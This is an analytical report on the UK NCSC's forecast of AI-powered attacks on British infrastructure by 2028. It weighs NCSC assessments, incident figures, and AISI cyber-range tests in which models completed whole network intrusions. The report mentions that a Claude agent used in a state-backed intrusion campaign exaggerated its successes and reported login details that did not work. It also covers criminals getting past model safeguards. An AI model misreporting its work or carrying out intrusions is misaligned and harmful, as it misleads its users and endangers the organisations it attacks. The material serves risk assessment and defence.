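Most of the evidence needed to judge whether the forecast came true will probably not be public. Victims rarely publish forensic findings, and the NCSC normally shares a victim's information only with permission. Even a victim willing to publish may not know enough. The British Library, which is not an infrastructure operator, published an unusually detailed report on the ransomware attack it suffered in 2023, but could not say for certain how the intruders got in, partly because they had destroyed servers.

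Regulators sometimes reveal more, but slowly. The Information Commissioner's Office fined Advanced £3.07 million in March 2025, more than two and a half years after the attack. It said the attackers had got in through a customer account that didn't have multi-factor authentication. At that pace, official findings on an attack in late 2028 would appear in 2031.

The quickest evidence would probably come from the malware. Security companies collect samples from their customers and from shared databases. If a program queries a model while it runs, the sample will usually contain instructions for the model or the address of a service, which makes narrow AI-powered malware fairly easy to recognise. The broad kind is much harder to confirm. Tidy comments and unusual consistency may suggest that a model wrote the code, but a careful human can write the same way, and a criminal can remove the comments.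 AI companies can sometimes confirm a model's involvement from their own records, as Anthropic did, but not if the criminal ran the model on their own computer.

An analyst would then have to connect the sample to an attack on British infrastructure. A security company might describe the malware but identify the victim only as "a European utility", while the operator confirms "a cyber incident" without mentioning the malware. Both statements could be true without giving the public enough evidence to confirm the forecast.

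The NCSC could settle the matter without naming anyone. It has been willing to discuss AI's role in a particular case. About three weeks after the October 2026 attacks on French supermarket refrigeration, Horne said they were not an AI attack, as ABC News' *UK will face AI cyberattacks on critical infrastructure by 2028, official says* (2026) reports. He blamed old equipment that no longer received updates, had default passwords and was connected directly to the internet. A similar statement that AI-powered malware was used in a ransomware attack on infrastructure would be good evidence that the forecast had come true, especially if the agency explained what the AI had done.

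The NCSC would also be judging its own forecast, which is worded loosely enough that it could easily be counted as correct. It could reduce this problem by stating now what it means by "AI-powered malware", whether suppliers count and when the forecast expires. Without such a statement, the absence of any reported attack by the end of 2028 would be difficult to interpret, since a qualifying attack might have happened without anyone outside the investigation hearing of it. Even if the NCSC announced that there had been none, one miss would be weak evidence about the quality of its judgement, because it had allowed a 10% to 20% chance of that outcome.

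## The NCSC's view: AI speeds up known methods of attack

The NCSC's forecast rests on the claim that AI makes the familiar steps of an intrusion faster and cheaper, and that attackers seldom need more than that. In the Annual Review's chapter on AI, the NCSC called AI "highly likely" to increase the speed, scale and efficiency of hostile actors, and "unlikely" (up to a 35% chance on the yardstick) to fundamentally change their goals. *National Cyber Security Centre warns of AI-powered cyberattacks on critical infrastructure* (O'Sullivan, 2026) reports that, for the most part, the agency does not expect attackers to hand whole attacks over to autonomous systems.

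### Why speed would be enough

Most successful attacks in the year under review relied on known flaws in internet-facing systems, stolen credentials or social engineering (tricking people into giving access), according to *NCSC annual review* (Constantin, 2026). Attackers have plenty of weaknesses to exploit, but they lack skilled people's time to research targets, write convincing messages, work out which flaw applies to which machine and read through stolen files. Much of this work is reading, writing and searching, which language models do well.

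A gang that can already get in through an unpatched server gains much more from finding ten others like it in an afternoon than from inventing a new technique, which might take months and might not work. When attacks take less effort, gangs can also go after victims who used to be too much trouble.

If this is right, AI-assisted attacks should increase while the weaknesses they exploit stay the same. The NCSC described almost exactly that three weeks after the review came out. Martin (2026) reports in *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* that the agency had seen a marked rise in attacks that used AI since September, and that it wrote that "none of the weaknesses being exploited are new or novel". The agency added that a forgotten key or an unprotected connection between programs might once have gone unnoticed for years but can now turn up in minutes. The NCSC has not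 published the numbers behind the "marked rise", so outsiders cannot tell how large it was.

### What AI changes at each stage

The NCSC's *The near-term impact of AI on the cyber threat*, from January 2024, contains a table of how much AI would increase the capability of three groups of attackers over the following two years. The NCSC calls this increase "uplift" and graded it in words. In the version below, 0 means no uplift, 1 minimal uplift, 2 moderate uplift, 3 "uplift" with no qualifier, and 4 significant uplift.

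| Stage | Most capable states | Other capable states, companies that sell to states, organised crime | Hackers for hire, opportunistic criminals, hacktivists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reconnaissance | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Deceiving people and stealing passwords | 3 | 3 | 4, from a low base |
| Tools (malware and exploits) | A realistic possibility of uplift | 1 | 2, from a low base |
| Lateral movement (spreading through the network) | 1 | 1 | 0 |
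| Exfiltration (copying out data) | 3 | 3 | 3 |

By May 2025 the NCSC thought attackers were "almost certainly" already using AI for most of this work, including researching victims, writing basic malware and processing stolen data.

**Reconnaissance.** Before an intrusion, attackers look for people to deceive and machines to break into. In 2024 the NCSC expected AI to make the search for vulnerable devices quicker and more precise. It judged that this was highly likely to further shorten the time owners have to install patches.

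In 2024, the NCSC expected AI to help attackers most with social engineering. Models could already write phishing messages without the spelling and translation mistakes that often give them away, and the agency thought it highly likely that such use would grow. It warned that even people who understand cyber security would struggle to tell whether an email or a password reset request was genuine. Since ransomware gangs often get their first access through phishing, the NCSC also judged it "likely" that criminals' use of AI would add to the global ransomware threat.

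**Finding and exploiting vulnerabilities.** In 2025, the NCSC considered it highly likely that the most significant development would come from AI-assisted work on flaws and exploits. It said AI would "almost certainly" make attackers better at exploiting known flaws by 2027, which would increase attacks on unpatched systems. It considered a similar improvement with zero-days "highly likely", but only for skilled attackers who can adapt a model or build their own.

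The NCSC also gave lower probabilities to claims about effects on the country than to claims about what attackers can do. It said faster exploitation of known flaws was highly likely to contribute to a greater threat to infrastructure and its suppliers, particularly through poorly secured operational technology. Horne's June 2026 forecast about legacy technology, which RUSI reported, follows from that judgement. But the agency saw only a "realistic possibility", meaning less than an even chance, that critical systems would become more vulnerable to advanced attackers by 2027, and that estimate assumed that defences lagged or did not change.

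**Malware.** In 2024 the NCSC thought that AI was likely to help people write malware more efficiently, but that the work would still depend on human expertise. It thought a model might produce malware that evades security filters only if somebody trained it on good examples, and saw a realistic possibility that the most capable states had enough of them. By 2025 the NCSC expected skilled attackers to keep experimenting with automation that rapidly alters malware to avoid detection. The table's rating of "minimal uplift" for organised crime, which includes established ransomware gangs, differs greatly from the November 2026 forecast about AI-powered malware. The two do not strictly conflict, since a gang can use AI to write malware without getting much better at it.

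**Stolen data.** All three groups got the same rating here. AI can summarise large collections of documents, so the NCSC thought it highly likely that attackers would find the most valuable material faster. This matters for extortion, because a gang has to know which files the victim would pay to keep private. In 2024 a gang threatened to release three terabytes of data from NHS Dumfries and Galloway, as O'Sullivan recounts. No group of criminals could read that much, and a model could at least sort it. (There is no indication that this gang used one.)

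### Who gains most, and what people still do

The NCSC has expected AI to benefit some attackers more than others. In 2024 it thought sophisticated uses of AI were highly likely to be limited to attackers with good training data, money, and expertise in both AI and hacking. In 2025 it wrote that only highly capable states would be able to use AI to its full potential in the near term, while most other groups would use commercial and open-source models. In the 2026 review, according to Constantin, the agency called it "almost certain" that AI will amplify attackers' skill.

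That is consistent with the 2024 table, even though the table gives its highest rating to the least skilled group, for social engineering, because that group improves "from a low base". Suppose AI lets a novice deceive three people a month instead of one, and lets an expert team break into 30 companies instead of 20. The novice has improved far more in proportion, but the experts have added more victims, and probably more important ones. A country worried about its power grid should therefore care mostly about the experts, though a small firm that gets phishing emails every day has more reason to worry about the novices.

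The NCSC also judged fully automated advanced attacks unlikely by 2027. It said skilled people would need to "remain in the loop", automating parts of an attack and directing the rest.

How much this limits attackers depends on how much work is left for people. In a hypothetical intrusion that needs 100 hours of skilled labour, if AI did 60 of those hours' work ten times faster, the attack would take 46 hours and the same team could carry out a little over twice as many. Even if AI did its share instantly, the remaining 40 hours would limit the team to two and a half times as many. If people had to spend only five hours on each attack, the limit would be 20 times as many. This is why the NCSC can expect a manageable increase for as long as people do a large part of the work, and why that expectation could quickly prove wrong if they stopped.

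### New ways in through AI systems

In 2025 the NCSC judged that the spread of AI through the UK's technology, especially critical national infrastructure, almost certainly gives attackers more to attack. Organisations increasingly connect AI to their data and even to operational technology. Attackers can then insert instructions into the text that a model processes, and use the model to reach other systems. The NCSC called this an "additional threat vector", which is in tension with its statement in the same assessment that AI would improve existing techniques "rather than creating novel threat vectors".

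The first statement concerns AI that the victim has installed, and the second concerns the attackers' own tools. The agency excluded attacks on AI tools from its 2024 assessment but has covered them since, and Woollacott reports that the 2026 review makes the same point about airports, hospitals and power stations. Horne's remark that AI has not invented new ways to attack therefore describes current incidents well, but it understates what the NCSC expects as infrastructure operators adopt AI.

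### The gap between systems that keep up and those that don't

AI also helps defenders, but the NCSC does not expect them to benefit equally. In 2025 it predicted that there would "almost certainly" be a digital divide between systems that keep pace with AI-enabled threats and a large proportion that are more vulnerable. It reasoned that there was only a remote chance that everyone would have access to AI for defence by 2027. A remote chance means at most 5%, so the chance that some will go without is at least 95%, the threshold for "almost certain". That some will go without is nearly a truism, because hardly any technology reaches everyone in two years, but the NCSC could be wrong that a large proportion of systems will be more vulnerable.

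The race to patch gives that part some support. A patch protects the owners who install it, but it also exposes those who don't, because attackers can use AI to study it for clues to the flaw. Each new patch therefore widens the gap between the two groups. By September 2026 software makers had been issuing patches at record rates for months, according to *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026), so owners who were slow to patch were falling behind faster.

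The NCSC's press release for its 2025 assessment describes a divide between organisations, while the assessment itself describes one between systems. The assessment's version is more useful for infrastructure because an intruder needs only one weak system. A hospital trust may have excellent protection for its email but also a laboratory machine that nobody can update. The press release adds that organisations that fall behind intensify the threat to the UK's digital infrastructure as a whole, which makes sense where they supply or connect to others.

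Access to AI may matter less to defenders than the ability to fix known flaws, though. Ransomware crippled Comhairle nan Eilean Siar, the council for Scotland's Western Isles, in November 2023. O'Sullivan reports that many of the vulnerabilities in that attack had come to light in 2021–22, and nobody fixed them. An AI scanner would mostly have found problems the council already knew about. Organisations like this lack the staff, money or attention to act on such findings, so AI that finds more flaws could just add to the backlog.

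### How the judgements have changed

| Subject | January 2024 | May 2025 | November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall effect | Almost certain to increase the volume and impact of attacks | Highly likely to increase the volume and impact of intrusions | Highly likely to increase speed, scale and efficiency |
| Where AI matters most | Social engineering | Highly likely to be work on flaws and exploits | Ransomware, social engineering and exploitation of flaws, all highly likely to gain by 2028 |
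| Automation | More advanced uses of AI unlikely before 2025 | Fully automated advanced attacks unlikely by 2027 | Mostly faster versions of existing techniques |
| States | The most capable states best placed to use AI | Only the most capable able to use its full potential | Routine use by China, Russia and others highly likely by 2028 |

The biggest change came between the first two assessments, when the NCSC's main concern moved from deceptive messages to flaws in software. Its 2024 judgements had assumed no major breakthrough in AI, but the agency noted that one could have significant implications for malware and zero-day exploits.

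The change in the first row from "almost certain" (at least 95%) to "highly likely" (at most 90%) is probably an accident of wording rather than a sign that the NCSC has become less sure. In its 2025 assessment, the NCSC also wrote that AI would "almost certainly" make parts of an intrusion more effective and lead to more frequent and intense threats. The agency seems surer that AI makes attackers' work more effective than that this results in more harm, which is a sensible distinction. Still, its judgements would be easier to follow for readers who rely on the yardstick if the NCSC repeated them in the same words and explained any change in probability.

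### How the earlier judgements have held up

The 2024 assessment covered the two years to January 2026. Later evidence supports its judgement about social engineering. According to the law firm blog Alston Privacy, the NCSC reported in its 2025 Annual Review that attackers had used AI to automate stages of attacks and to run fully automated spear-phishing campaigns, which send each target a tailored message. This shows that attackers adopted the technique, but not how many more people they fooled.

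The main prediction, that attacks would increase in number and impact, is much harder to check. The NCSC had written that increases in the volume, complexity and impact of attacks would indicate that attackers had used AI effectively. This is a poor test because attacks can also increase for other reasons. The incident counts do not meet it anyway, since nationally significant incidents fell from 204 in the 2025 review, according to POST, to 80.

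In April 2026, Horne said the number of incidents was "fairly steady", according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Faces a Cyber ‘Perfect Storm’ Driven by Tech Advances*, which is hard to reconcile with that fall. At a steady 204 a year, or 17 a month, the new total would have passed 80 by the end of January. Either he meant incidents of all kinds, or the NCSC later changed how it classified them. Without an explanation from the agency, the fall does not refute the prediction.

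The 2024 assessment probably underestimated how much AI would help attackers with malware. The NCSC thought that any limited uplift in malware and exploits was highly likely to go to attackers who were already capable. The criminal whom Anthropic caught selling ransomware in August 2025 seemed unable to build the hard parts without Anthropic's model, which counts against that judgement. However, the case fits the assessment's own table, which rates the uplift in tools as greater for novices than for organised crime.

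The agency also expected high-quality training data to remain crucial, and thought stolen data would almost certainly improve attackers' models over time. Attackers have largely not needed their own models. According to Martin, the NCSC wrote that AI was making attackers faster and cutting their costs largely because they could combine widely available hacking software with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers", who sell unauthorised access to commercial models. The 2024 assessment had noted a realistic possibility that data and expertise would matter less as better models spread, and this caveat described events better than the main judgement.

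The 2025 assessment covers the period to 2027, so any judgement of its accuracy is provisional. Its predictions about the trade in tools have been fairly accurate. The NCSC expected skilled criminals to get around the safeguards on AI models and on commercial software for testing a company's defences. In November 2026 it found attackers using AI agents with software originally built for authorised security tests. Organisations in several sectors had reported such incidents, and one of these tools was reportedly behind a breach at the European Commission in October.

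The NCSC's prediction about stealth has been less accurate so far. The agency thought it highly likely that by 2027 skilled attackers would be using AI-enabled automation both to operate at scale and to avoid detection. The agents it described in November do work at scale, searching exhaustively, learning from failures at once and costing little to run. But they are noisy and easy to detect. The NCSC warned that future versions might be quieter, and some attackers may already be using quiet ones without its knowledge, because it mostly learns about intrusions that somebody noticed.

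The NCSC judgement most at risk of being wrong is that fully automated advanced attacks are unlikely by 2027. Martin reports that during security tests in the summer of 2026, AI models made by four companies (OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google) got into real systems. They mostly did so by basic means, such as reusing exposed login details, so the NCSC could fairly reply that these were not advanced attacks. That reply would make the forecast easier to defend but less useful, because by the agency's own account most attackers need only basic methods. The agency's tone has also become more urgent since the 2028 assessment came out. In *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response*, published on the NCSC's website in December 2026, Haigh argued that the progress of frontier models "changes the risk calculus for all organisations".

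## Two rival views: the danger is months away, or not yet visible

Tests of AI models suggest that the attack the NCSC forecasts could come well before 2028, while records of real attacks suggest that AI has changed little so far. The NCSC and its partner agencies supplied much of the evidence for both views. The two views differ mostly on how soon attackers will use AI to do in real networks what models can already do in simulated ones.

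### The case that 2028 is too late

On 22 June 2026 the agencies of the Five Eyes, an intelligence-sharing alliance of the UK, the US, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, published a joint warning about AI and cyber security. They expected AI to transform both attack and defence, and Martin quotes them as saying "The timeline is not years, it is months." GCHQ, the NCSC's parent agency, belongs to the alliance, so it had endorsed that timeline more than four months before the NCSC published its forecast for 2028.

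*Five Eyes on AIs* (2026), a summary by the law firm Mishcon de Reya for its clients, reports that the agencies expected AI to intensify existing activity rather than simply replace it with new methods. Attackers would research targets, deceive people and write malware faster and on a larger scale. AI was already helping them find weaknesses and develop exploits, especially in critical systems built on legacy technology. This is close to the NCSC's own account, so the main difference is the timing.

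Even the timing differs less than it seems to, because an attack next month would still count as "by 2028". The difference lies in how likely an early attack is. The NCSC's forecast of an 80% chance by the end of 2028 implies a monthly chance of about 6%. An 80% chance of the same attack within six months would imply a monthly chance of 1 − 0.2^(1/6), or about 24%. The Five Eyes agencies made no such claim about ransomware in British infrastructure. They described a change in what AI makes possible, and criminals may take a while to use it widely.

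### The Zero Energy test

The strongest evidence for a short timetable came on 1 December 2026 from the AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body that tests advanced models, often before their release. AISI has models attack simulated networks, known as cyber ranges, from start to finish. In April, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete The Last Ones, a range that imitates a small, weakly defended company network. By December, two OpenAI models had solved a much harder range, Zero Energy, according to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026).

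Zero Energy imitates the IT network of a fictional company that produces sensitive commercial research. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that AISI built the range with the security firm SpecterOps and that the NCSC reviewed the design. AISI had planted a weak path for models to find in its earlier ranges. It planted none in Zero Energy and followed many of the practices that defenders recommend, so the models had to find an unintended route.

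The scores below on the two older ranges come from *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*, and those on Zero Energy come from AISI and Constantin.

| Range | Task | Model | Successful runs | Median time and cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | 32-step attack on a weakly defended company network | Claude Mythos Preview, earlier version | 3 of 10 | – |
| The Last Ones | As above | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 | – |
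| The Last Ones | As above | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 of 10 | – |
| Cooling Tower | Attack on an industrial control system | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | 3 of 10 | – |
| Zero Energy | Attack on a better-defended company network with no planted route | GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – |
| Zero Energy | As above | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours, $429 |
| Zero Energy | As above | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours, $168 |

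GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50 in model usage. The range had taken five months to build, and the models solved it the first time AISI used it. "We expected this range to hold for a lot longer," wrote Henry de Zoete, AISI's chief executive. The UK's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said nobody had expected a model to solve it until 2027, according to Geo News' *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026).

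Twelve successes in 12 runs are strong evidence about this network. If the model's true success rate there were 78%, it would succeed in all 12 runs only about one time in 20, so the true rate is probably higher. But every run was against the same network, so the results are much weaker evidence of how often the model would get into a dozen different companies.

AISI also noted that the models formed hypotheses, ran experiments, and built or repaired their own tools, which it had not seen models do in its ranges before. A model that does original research can try something else when known techniques fail, which complicates the NCSC's view that attackers will mostly use AI to speed up those techniques. Still, an attacker who can get in with a stolen password has no reason to pay for original research.

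AI cyber capabilities have advanced faster than AISI expected more than once. AISI tracks models by time horizon, roughly the length of task a model can complete, measured by how long a human expert would need. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model* reports that in November 2025 AISI estimated that models' cyber capabilities were doubling every eight months, and that by February 2026 it had shortened the estimate to 4.7 months. Capability would grow about 2.8-fold in a year at the first rate and about 5.9-fold at the second. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then substantially exceeded the faster trend, although AISI could not tell whether this was a new trend or a single jump. AISI also cautioned that no single benchmark measures capability precisely, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*.

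### What the simulation left out

Zero Energy had no security team, so nobody would disconnect a machine or cancel a password, however obvious the models' activity was. AISI says the results do not establish whether a model could avoid detection, keep its access or cause harm in a live network. KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026) adds that the range was smaller than most company networks and had no cloud systems or real users. A configuration mistake also gave the models more internal access at the start than AISI had intended, although they had no login details.

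How much the missing defenders matter depends on whether anyone is monitoring the target's network. An attack that began at six on a Friday evening and took GPT-6.2 Astra's median time would finish at about half past nine on Saturday morning. A bank with analysts on duty all night would have a good chance of stopping it. A small water company whose IT staff work office hours might not notice until Monday.

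The available evidence suggests that models have improved less at hiding than at breaking in. The security company Irregular tested GPT-6 Astra separately. Its *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports an average success rate of 100% both at simulated network attacks and at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, compared with 94% and 85% for GPT-5.6 Sol. But on evasion, GPT-6 Astra scored 52% and the older model 51%. This fits the NCSC's observation in November that attackers' AI agents were noisy and easy to detect.

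Irregular also found that GPT-6 Astra could not successfully attack fully hardened targets. That seems to conflict with OpenAI's "Critical" rating, which requires the ability either to develop working zero-day exploits in many hardened, critical real-world systems without human help, or to devise and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets from a general goal. AISI said its results supported OpenAI's view that both Astra models meet that threshold. The testers may have meant different things by "hardened". Zero Energy had stronger security controls than AISI's earlier ranges, but it would have been harder still to attack with a defender watching the network.

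AISI nevertheless described its findings as "a floor, not a ceiling", because it believed the models could probably do more than it had observed. But the test had no defenders, which made it easier than a real attack, so the models might succeed less often against a well-run organisation than they did in the test.

The weakly run organisations matter more to the NCSC's forecast, because a ransomware attack on a single operator's office computers would probably be enough to fulfil it. The three successes in ten attempts on Cooling Tower are more relevant to the fear of physical sabotage.

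### The NCSC's response in December

The Zero Energy result prompted Haigh to publish the NCSC post the same day on a "major step change" in offensive capability. According to KBY Technologies, the NCSC called the result "a significant step up in cyber capability" and told organisations that any analysis of their cyber risk from 2025 or earlier was now likely out of date.

The NCSC was more cautious about what the models could do to real organisations. It thought it "possible – perhaps likely" that the latest models could compromise some UK company networks, particularly those that fall short of Cyber Essentials, a government-backed set of basic controls, or the more demanding Cyber Assessment Framework. But it warned against treating the results as proof that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation today, and thought defenders could probably detect such attacks. The phrase "possible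 – perhaps likely" does not match any single range on the probability yardstick. It reads as a quick reaction to a new result, and is a weaker basis for planning than a formal assessment.

In May 2025, the NCSC judged that fully automated advanced attacks were unlikely by 2027. That judgement dates from a period the NCSC now considers out of date. In Zero Energy, GPT-6.2 Astra carried out an entire attack, including original research, without human help. The NCSC could reasonably say that an advanced attack must also succeed against defenders, but its judgement now depends heavily on that condition.

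AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra from 10 to 13 November, a week after the Annual Review came out, so the review's 2028 forecast could not have taken the results into account. A forecast written in December might have had an earlier date or a higher probability.

### When attackers would get the same abilities

AISI switched off the models' cyber safeguards for the test. A criminal who uses the public version of GPT-6.2 Astra has to get past them, so the results do not reflect what that criminal could do today. This may be the main reason a model can pass a government's hardest test without a visible wave of attacks following.

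Safeguards restrain open-weight models much less, since anyone can download, modify and run them privately. The Decoder's *Open weight models now match frontier cyber performance* reports AISI's estimate that these models were four to seven months behind the best closed models. The gap had been six to ten months for most of 2025. If the four-to-seven-month gap holds, open models could match GPT-6.2 Astra's November performance between March and June 2027.

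The NCSC's forecast is similar but less exact. According to KBY Technologies, the NCSC thinks open models will likely reach comparable abilities during 2027. A more exact forecast would be hard to justify because AISI measured the gap using progress up to February 2026. AISI warned that its result does not predict whether open models will reproduce the later jumps made by Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, and the Astra models came after those.

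Even on the looser date, an open model with these abilities would be available to a ransomware gang for at least a year before the end of 2028, so the forecast is a weak reason to wait. The gang would need to own or rent the hardware to run it, but running the model cost a median of $168 for each success in the test, which is unlikely to deter a group that hopes for a large ransom.

### How much AI agents have done in real intrusions

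The most detailed public case is more than a year old. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a group it judged with high confidence to be sponsored by the Chinese state had used its Claude models to try to break into about 30 organisations, and had succeeded with a small number of them. Anthropic estimated that AI did 80% to 90% of the work. People chose the targets and made perhaps four to six important decisions in each operation, such as whether to go from studying a network to exploiting it. The model also exaggerated its successes and sometimes reported login details that did not work, so people had to check its claims.

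If those percentages roughly measure labour, attacks could increase greatly. A team still doing 20% of the work could carry out at most five times as many operations as before, and one doing 10% at most ten times as many. The model's false claims would lower both figures, because people would spend some of the saved time checking them.

Three months earlier, Anthropic had described a criminal version of the same approach, in which one person used an agent to break into at least 17 organisations and extort them. The two cases show that agents using 2025 models could already do most of an intrusion, though a person still chose the targets and decided what to do with the results.

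The more recent cases are less well documented. An AFP report carried by Geo News mentions separate "AI-assisted" attacks on the Canadian government, the European Commission and a UK government department. "AI-assisted" could cover anything from a phishing message that a model polished to an intrusion that an agent ran almost alone. We can't count these attacks as evidence of autonomy without knowing how much people did.

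During security evaluations in the summer of 2026, some models reached real systems rather than simulated ones, which makes these incidents useful evidence. But the models mostly got in by basic means, so the incidents show more about how easy the systems were to enter than about how advanced the models had become.

State programmes may be further along than the public cases suggest. The Record's *UK cyber agency handling four major incidents a week* (2026) refers to leaked Chinese technical documents that outline AI systems designed to move through defended networks undetected. AISI did not test this ability. However, the documents describe what the developers were trying to build, which is weak evidence that the systems work.

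### The case that attacks have changed little

The opposing view rests mainly on data. AI has greatly increased the number of flaws that people find, so if attackers were benefiting as much, attacks should have risen too. When Horne launched the review in November, experts had still not seen a matching rise in exploitation. Martin had reported the same in September, three months after the Five Eyes statement, and noted that the nature of the promised "fundamental transformation" remained unclear.

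The ways attackers get in also look familiar. In the review, 88% of incidents at large organisations began with one of four methods, all of which security managers already knew in 2016.

This is weaker evidence than it appears, because the categories record how an intruder got in, not how the intruder prepared. If an AI agent finds an unpatched web application in minutes and exploits it, the incident is recorded as an attack on a public application, just as it would be if a person had spent a week on it. A phishing message written by a model is likewise recorded as phishing. The NCSC expects AI to speed up these same methods, so on its view the figure could stay near 88% even if the number of attacks tripled.

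Figures from New Zealand give the argument some support. *Quarter One sees significant cyber incidents*, from the country's NCSC, records 1,164 incidents in the first three months of 2026, only slightly more than in the previous quarter. Phishing and the theft of login details were the most common. But direct financial losses rose by 76%, to $5.6 million. Individuals lost most of that money, and a few large frauds could explain the rise, but the figures show that harm can grow quickly while the number of incidents barely changes. The quarter also ended before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview.

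Some specialists doubt parts of the wider alarm. In April 2026 Martin Riley, chief technology officer of the security company Bridewell, told Infosecurity Magazine that his firm was not seeing Russian state hackers directly target British infrastructure "in volume right now". His remark supports only a small part of the case that little has changed, because it covered only Russia and did not concern AI, and he expected more attacks linked to Iran.

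The argument has been harder to make since late November, when the NCSC reported a marked rise in attacks that used AI. It can still be made, because the number of attacks that use AI can rise without a rise in the total number of attacks. This would happen if a gang that used to write its own scripts now generated them with a model but broke into the same number of companies.

### Whether serious incidents really fell

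The NCSC's headline count of nationally significant incidents seems to be the best support for the view that little has changed. It fell to 80 in the year to August 2026, from 204 the year before. The 2026 figures below come from Constantin, and those for the two earlier years come from TechRadar's *UK is being hit by more cyberattacks than ever before, NCSC warns* and Infosecurity Magazine's *UK: NCSC Reports 130% Spike in "Nationally Significant" Cyber Incidents* (2025). The last column is calculated from the others.

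| Year to August | Reports received | Incidents the NCSC supported | Nationally significant | Share of supported incidents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 1,957 | 430 | 89 | 21% |
| 2025 | 1,727 | 429 | 204 | 48% |
| 2026 | 1,831 | 337 | 80 | 24% |

The NCSC rated almost half of the incidents it supported in 2025 as nationally significant, compared with between a fifth and a quarter in 2024 and 2026. Either 2025 was exceptionally bad, or the NCSC applied the label more broadly that year.

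Deciding which attacks are "nationally significant" takes judgement. Insurance Times described such attacks in 2025 as those that have a serious impact on a large organisation or on government, or that pose a considerable risk to central government or essential services. Careful analysts could disagree about what is "serious" or "considerable", and a small change in how they read those words could change whether dozens of incidents qualify.

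Horne said in April 2026 that the number of incidents was steady, which makes a real fall harder to believe. He meant nationally significant incidents rather than incidents of every kind, since The Record reports him as saying that the NCSC was handling four nationally significant incidents a week. At that rate, the NCSC would have handled about 130 between the start of September and his speech, already well above its later total for the whole year.

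Horne may have been loosely repeating the previous year's average, since 204 a year is about four a week. Otherwise the NCSC must have counted differently in April and November, for example by downgrading many of its early ratings on review or by adopting a narrower definition. It is not publicly clear which happened.

Reclassification cannot explain the whole fall in incidents that met the national threshold. Their number fell by 124, but the number of supported incidents below the threshold rose by only 32, from 225 to 257. The total the NCSC supported therefore fell by 92, whereas moving incidents to a lower category would have left it unchanged. However, the NCSC also decides which incidents need its support, so the total could have fallen because the agency became more selective or because victims turned to private firms.

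The 200 or more infrastructure incidents Horne cited in June are also hard to compare with the 80. They date from the 12 months to May 2026, according to Telecompaper's *NCSC warns hostile states are increasing attacks on critical infrastructure*, a period that shares nine months with the review's. Unless very many of the 200 fell in the summer of 2025, most of them cannot have been nationally significant under the review's count. Many may indeed have fallen below that threshold, since an intrusion at a supplier may do little harm, but this means the 80 is a poor guide to how often attackers reach infrastructure.

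The number of reports, the measure that depends least on the NCSC's judgement, rose by a modest 6% and is still below the 2024 figure. The number also depends on whether victims notice attacks and report them.

So the figures do not show that serious attacks became rarer. They are evidence against a surge before September 2026, because neither reports nor supported incidents jumped. The reporting year ended ten weeks after the Five Eyes statement and before the rise in AI-enabled attacks that the NCSC described in November, so a surge that began in the autumn would first appear in the 2027 review.

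### What would separate the two views

A count of serious incidents would be the most useful evidence, provided that the NCSC kept the definition fixed. At 80 a year, the NCSC would expect about 20 a quarter, and chance would typically move that by four or five either way if incidents were independent. A doubling to 40 would therefore stand out within three months. A single campaign that hit many organisations could cause the same jump, so the NCSC would also have to publish the number of separate campaigns. It could make earlier years comparable by re-rating the 2025 and 2026 incidents under one set of rules.

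The number of victims per attacker would help too. If AI saves skilled labour, as the NCSC argues, the same gangs should be able to attack more organisations at once, and a larger share of victims should be smaller organisations that used to be too much trouble. If gangs use AI only to replace their old tools, neither figure should change much.

Investigators could also record how much of each intrusion people carried out themselves. The label "AI-assisted" can describe an attack in which a person chose the target and an agent did the rest, or one in which a model only translated the ransom note. The first would be much stronger evidence for the shorter timetable.

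AISI could add a working security team to a range like Zero Energy. If the models still succeeded in most runs, the best argument for treating the December result as only a laboratory finding would no longer hold. If the defenders usually caught them within the first hour, operators with good monitoring would have more time than the headline scores suggest, but those with no monitoring at night would not.

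The evidence will probably be most informative once an open-weight model can solve Zero Energy, because attackers will then no longer need to get past a company's safeguards. If exploitation and serious incidents rise within a few months of that, the Five Eyes agencies will have been right about the timescale to within a year. If incidents still have not risen by the end of 2028, a shortage of capable AI is very unlikely to have been what held attackers back.

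## Whether attackers or defenders gain more from finding flaws faster

Defenders can use the same AI tools as attackers and are allowed to fix the flaws they find, so the NCSC expects them to stay ahead. Evidence from 2026 supports this for software that its makers still maintain and its owners can update quickly. Much of the equipment in power stations and waterworks is no longer maintained by its makers and cannot be updated quickly.

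### The claim of a "structural advantage"

The NCSC wrote in the Annual Review that the "structural advantage will remain with defenders" because, as Martin reports, they "own or operate the environment" and so can monitor it, change it and decide what counts as acceptable behaviour. A company can list its own machines, while an intruder has to discover them from outside. The company can also close unneeded connections and set an alarm for when a computer in the accounts office starts contacting hundreds of others.

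AI could help with most of this. AISI's *Harnessing frontier AI for cyber defence*, which introduces a blog post AISI wrote with the NCSC, lists three uses: hardening systems, detecting and investigating threats, and automating responses.

The NCSC wrote that the advantage "is not a given" and depends on clear direction, investment and "disciplined adoption". These conditions make the claim hard to test, because if defenders lose ground, the agency can say that they did not invest enough. It also did not use a term from the probability yardstick to say how likely the advantage is. The claim makes more sense as a statement about what defenders could achieve than as a forecast.

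Six weeks before the review came out, Dave Chismon, the NCSC's chief technology officer for architecture, argued in *One does not simply defend agentically* that AI currently favours attackers and that defenders cannot use it in the same way. According to Martin, Chismon's argument starts from how each side knows it has succeeded. An exploit either works or fails, and automated tools do well with such a clear signal. A defender who changes a firewall rule and then sees no attack can't tell whether the rule made any difference.

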